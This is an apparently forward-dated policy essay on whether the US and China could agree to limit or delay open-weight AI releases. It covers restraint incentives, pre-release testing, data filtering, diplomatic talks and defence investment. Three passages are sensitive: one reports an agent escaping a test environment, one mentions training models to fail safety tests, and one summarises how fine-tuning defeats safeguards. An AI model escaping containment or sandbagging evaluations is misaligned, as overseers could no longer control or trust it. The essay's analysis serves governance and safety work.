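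Small labs may not care about the future at all. A start-up that will run out of money within a year can gain users by publishing now, while others bear the retaliation. Each government would have to control its own companies, and Beijing is better placed to do so. Its draft export licences would give it a legal means of keeping a promise, and it has a stake in one of the main publishers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. American export rules exempt published technology, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let a regulator block a release, so an American president could promise restraint and be unable to stop a start-up from publishing a model.

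The United States would also give up less than China by promising not to publish, since American labs already keep their best models closed. An American threat to retaliate by publishing would be weak, because a free model as good as Claude would hurt Anthropic at least as much as Moonshot. Washington would probably have to offer something else.

Suppose Beijing gets 2 in each period from open releases and 1 from holding back, whatever American labs publish. Washington offers a concession worth x per period in return for a promise to hold back, and withdraws it permanently if a Chinese lab publishes. Beijing gets 1 + x every period if it keeps the promise. If it breaks the promise just after receiving the concession, it gets 2 + x once and 2 in every later period. Restraint holds if the discount factor δ is at least 1/x. A concession worth 2 requires a δ of at least 1/2, and one worth 1 or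 less is never enough.

Chinese contacts most often asked Graylin and colleagues for the removal of companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. This concession suits a repeated game because Washington can put a company back on a list if the Chinese side breaks its promise. The main argument against it is that it gives Chinese firms real capability in return for a promise. Some contacts doubted that the United States would keep its side of a deal. They could point out that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to chips three days before the two presidents met in November.

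### Six possible agreements

| Agreement | What each side gives up | How others can check | Who can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for hacking and biological dangers before release | A few weeks, and some secrecy | Repeat the tests on the published weights | A lab that skips the tests or trains a model to fail them |
| A capability ceiling for published weights | Its most capable open releases | Test the published weights | Any lab above the ceiling, or a user who fine-tunes a permitted model past it |
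| A delay in which defenders patch | Some early users | Compare the dates of hosted access and publication | A lab outside the agreement, or a thief |
| Filtering dangerous training data | Some scientific knowledge in the model | Fine-tune the weights and see whether the ability appears | A careless lab, or a user who supplies the missing data |
| Rules for hosting sites | Some of the sites' independence | Look at what the sites offer | Users who send each other files directly |
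| Incident notification | Secrecy about failures | Hardly at all | Either government, by staying silent |

**Testing before release** would build on what some labs already do. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service 11 days before publishing the weights, and it waited 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The British and American institutes tested K3 during those 11 days. An agreement could set a minimum interval and guarantee that testers from both countries get access when it begins.

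Testing a hosted model can miss what people will do with the weights after release. To address this, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as good as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological weapons before publishing it in 2025. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High danger level. A testing agreement would be much more useful if it required developers to fine-tune their models for misuse in this way.

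China has people who could do the work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which compares models on hundreds of tests, but Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be judging its competitors. Several people at the conference nonetheless raised, unprompted, the idea of an international standard for safety testing modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

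**A capability ceiling** would ban the publication of models that exceed a set level on agreed tests. The countries might, for instance, forbid publishing any model that can take full control of a browser in ExploitBench, which K3 never did in July. The limit would have to be some way below the ability that worries them, because users can make a model more capable after release by fine-tuning it and giving it better tools. The ceiling would restrict China most, since Chinese labs publish their best models.

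**A delay** costs the publisher less than a ceiling does, because the lab can sell hosted access while it waits. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs' hosted services earn little from text models at home and now grow mainly through foreign customers. Labs currently wait about two weeks, but Landolt and colleagues estimate that defenders need 19 weeks to fix a flaw and deliver the fix. Adding four months to the present lag of about three would leave the best published model roughly seven months behind the closed frontier.

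**Hosting sites** such as Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope can remove a file within minutes, but only from their own pages. Mistral released its first model in September 2023 through a file-sharing network, where no single company could take it down. Rules for hosting sites would therefore mainly reduce casual misuse.

**Incident notification** was designed with closed models in mind. OpenAI can see when someone uses its servers to attack a hospital, but Moonshot can't see what someone does with Kimi on rented chips. The victim, the cloud company or the police would usually notice first, so a useful channel would have to accept their reports. The model can't be withdrawn after a warning, but the other country can learn from the warning which software to fix.

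Graylin and colleagues point to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, without limiting the size of either navy. Each captain could see a breach immediately, and neither side wanted a collision. An AI agreement could similarly begin with common definitions of an incident and a shared set of tests. The comparison is weaker for a ban on publication, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model the way a captain can turn away from a ship that is too close.

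Under the formula, promises are easier to keep if they cover only biological weapons. Few customers pay for help with dangerous pathogens, so a lab gains little by publishing a model that offers it. If T is 3.1 instead of 4, restraint requires a δ of only 0.05 when g = 0 and 0.09 when g = 1. Hacking ability is harder to give up because it comes with the coding ability that customers want. Graylin and colleagues expect Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists than to proposals about AI escaping human control, which also favours an agreement on biological weapons.

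### Safeguards meant to survive publication

Publishers would give up less under an agreement if they could remove a dangerous ability and still release the rest of the model. Ordinary refusal training fails at this because anyone with the weights can undo it. Researchers have instead tried to make safeguards resist fine-tuning or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the first method. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover a dangerous ability, then adjusted the weights so the attack would fail. They reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues (2024) tested defences of this type in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that fairly small changes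 to the attack could defeat them. Governments may therefore place too much confidence in a safeguard because it survives the attacks its designers thought of.

Filtering training data has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text on subjects related to biological weapons, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text on those subjects over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

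The protection comes mostly from the attacker's lack of suitable text. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the rule of six operations per token per weight. An H100 working at 40% of its maximum speed could finish in about nine hours, which would cost under $20 at $2 an hour. Someone who already has 300 million tokens of good text on biological weapons probably has expert help and needs the model less.

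O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. An agent that searches scientific papers might therefore recover much of what the developer had removed. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, since repairing a flaw in code takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one.

A country could check another's data filtering without seeing the training data, by fine-tuning the published weights and measuring how quickly the ability returns. The same test would show how easily fine-tuning could undo Moonshot's reduction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits. If an afternoon of fine-tuning restored that ability, the reduction would do little to stop organised criminals.

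### What governments and companies have agreed

None of the arrangements made by December 2026 limits what a developer may publish.

| Arrangement | Status | Does it cover open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed, with the details undefined | Sets no rule for them |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Spoken understanding on military decisions | Only if the planned exchange on testing extends to them |
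| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Non-binding guidance | Warns of the risks but sets no limit |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary promises by companies | Has no separate rule for publishing weights |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Encourages sharing |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November 2026 | Proposal | Does not distinguish open from closed models |

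After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Both governments also promised a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel.

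Trump was more sceptical than his officials' work suggested. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York.

The plan closest to an agreement on open release came from Bessent on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would let them discuss a model before its weights came out, but sharing methods would not commit either country to act on the results.

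Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The achievement Bessent described afterwards was an agreement that humans should be involved in any major military action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent also called staying ahead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that relies on its lead has less reason to offer China something in return for holding models back.

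The leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Independent checks could apply to models before publication. But Krasodomski stresses in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

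China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warns that publishing a model can spread its flaws to other products and make misuse easier. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have also proposed "red lines" for dangers that developers should never accept and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Chinese companies seem less interested. According to Graylin and colleagues, they generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations, and the regulators worry mainly about political content. Kristy Loke, one of the contributors, expects Beijing to avoid a blanket ban on open models and to explore risk tiers and testing before release.

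Some Chinese developers have made their own promises. Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined OpenAI, Google, Meta and others in making commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds they would set themselves. They also agreed to protect weights they haven't released. Each company decides when publishing a model would cross its threshold, and the commitments include no penalty.

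The World AI Cooperation Organization would be an awkward place to negotiate restraint on open releases. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil but no major Western democracy, and China presents it as a way of sharing AI with developing countries. Graylin and colleagues still recommend that outsiders help with its technical work on testing standards. Those standards could later matter for open models, since many members will use such models.

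OpenAI's proposal is more ambitious. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal doesn't set the first limit, name a body to check compliance or specify a penalty for a lab that breaks the rules.

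Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Anyone can calculate it for a model with published weights, but outsiders need a lab's help to do so for a closed model. Perplexity is a poor guide to particular dangers, because two models may predict text equally well even if only one has had extensive training in hacking.

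A single limit for all models would also fail to keep dangerous abilities out of published weights. If closed labs stopped at the limit, open developers a few months behind would soon reach it and publish models as capable as the best closed ones. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. By that standard, published models need a lower limit, because nobody can monitor private copies.

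### Who would lose from restraint

Limits on open models would help the companies that sell closed ones. Roytburg observes that a few rich companies can most easily afford the testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic want. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. He cited the July break-in, when his company had to use a Chinese open model.

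The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A ceiling on general ability would give OpenAI and Anthropic a permanent protected market, and governments should be suspicious when either company asks for one. A rule against publishing knowledge of biological weapons would protect almost none of their sales. Governments could also pay for the tests, exempt models clearly below the danger level, and require closed labs to give qualified defenders the help that Hugging Face couldn't get. These measures would reduce the closed labs' advantage but not remove it, because with any delay in publication they would face weaker free competitors for longer.

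Poorer countries have a separate complaint. According to Roytburg, Pakistan warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to rely on closed ones. The article opposes limits on American open releases because these users would turn to Chinese models, which already made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. That reason would no longer hold if China accepted the same limits.

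A short delay in open releases would do poorer countries little harm. A ministry that wants to translate forms or tutor schoolchildren can do so with a model seven months behind the frontier. Many of these countries also have old software and few security staff, so a dangerous release would hurt them badly. Telling them to use hosted models instead is less convincing, because a government that remembers the June shutdown of Anthropic's models has good reason to want its own copy of a model's weights. An agreement that restricted only a few dangerous abilities would let it have one.

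Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council that governments should first agree on small measures almost every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify each other's promises. A ban on use would not stop anyone from publishing a model, but it could lead to shared tests of whether a model can help make such weapons.

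### Accepting diffusion and investing in defence

Some writers would rather prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities than try to prevent it. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use it to strengthen defences, because the capability will become cheap and spread whatever they do. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure.

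Defences work no matter where an attacker's model came from. A hospital that installs updates automatically is better protected against attacks that use a stolen American model or a published Chinese one. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can refuse dangerous orders without knowing which model helped the customer. A country can also make these improvements alone, without having to trust any other country.

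A 2025 case shows how this can work in biology. Researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins and found that many of the new versions got past the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They gave the suppliers a fix before publishing their results. The fix was a large improvement, though the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

Defences also keep reducing damage after a delay has ended. Suppose attacks using open models cause a country 100 units of damage a year. Delaying the models by six months prevents 50 units, but only once. Better defences that prevent a quarter of the damage save 25 units every year, so after two years they have prevented more in total than the delay. This comparison leaves out the price of the defences, and it changes if an agreement delays every later generation of models too.

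That price is one of the main weaknesses of relying on defence alone. Hospitals and small companies have known for decades that they should replace old software, but many haven't because they lack money and staff, and attackers' models improve in the meantime. Biological attacks are even harder to defend against. A software company can send out a fix within days, but producing and distributing a vaccine takes months, and one successful attack could kill a great many people before then.

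Governments could therefore rely mainly on defence to deal with hacking, where restraint means giving up a lot and open models are already capable. They could seek agreement first on biological weapons, where restraint means giving up little and defence is slow. Good defences make restraint harder to sustain, because they reduce the harm when both countries publish, which raises P. If P rises from 1 to 2 in the original example and the other payoffs stay the same, the minimum δ rises from 1/3 to 1/2.
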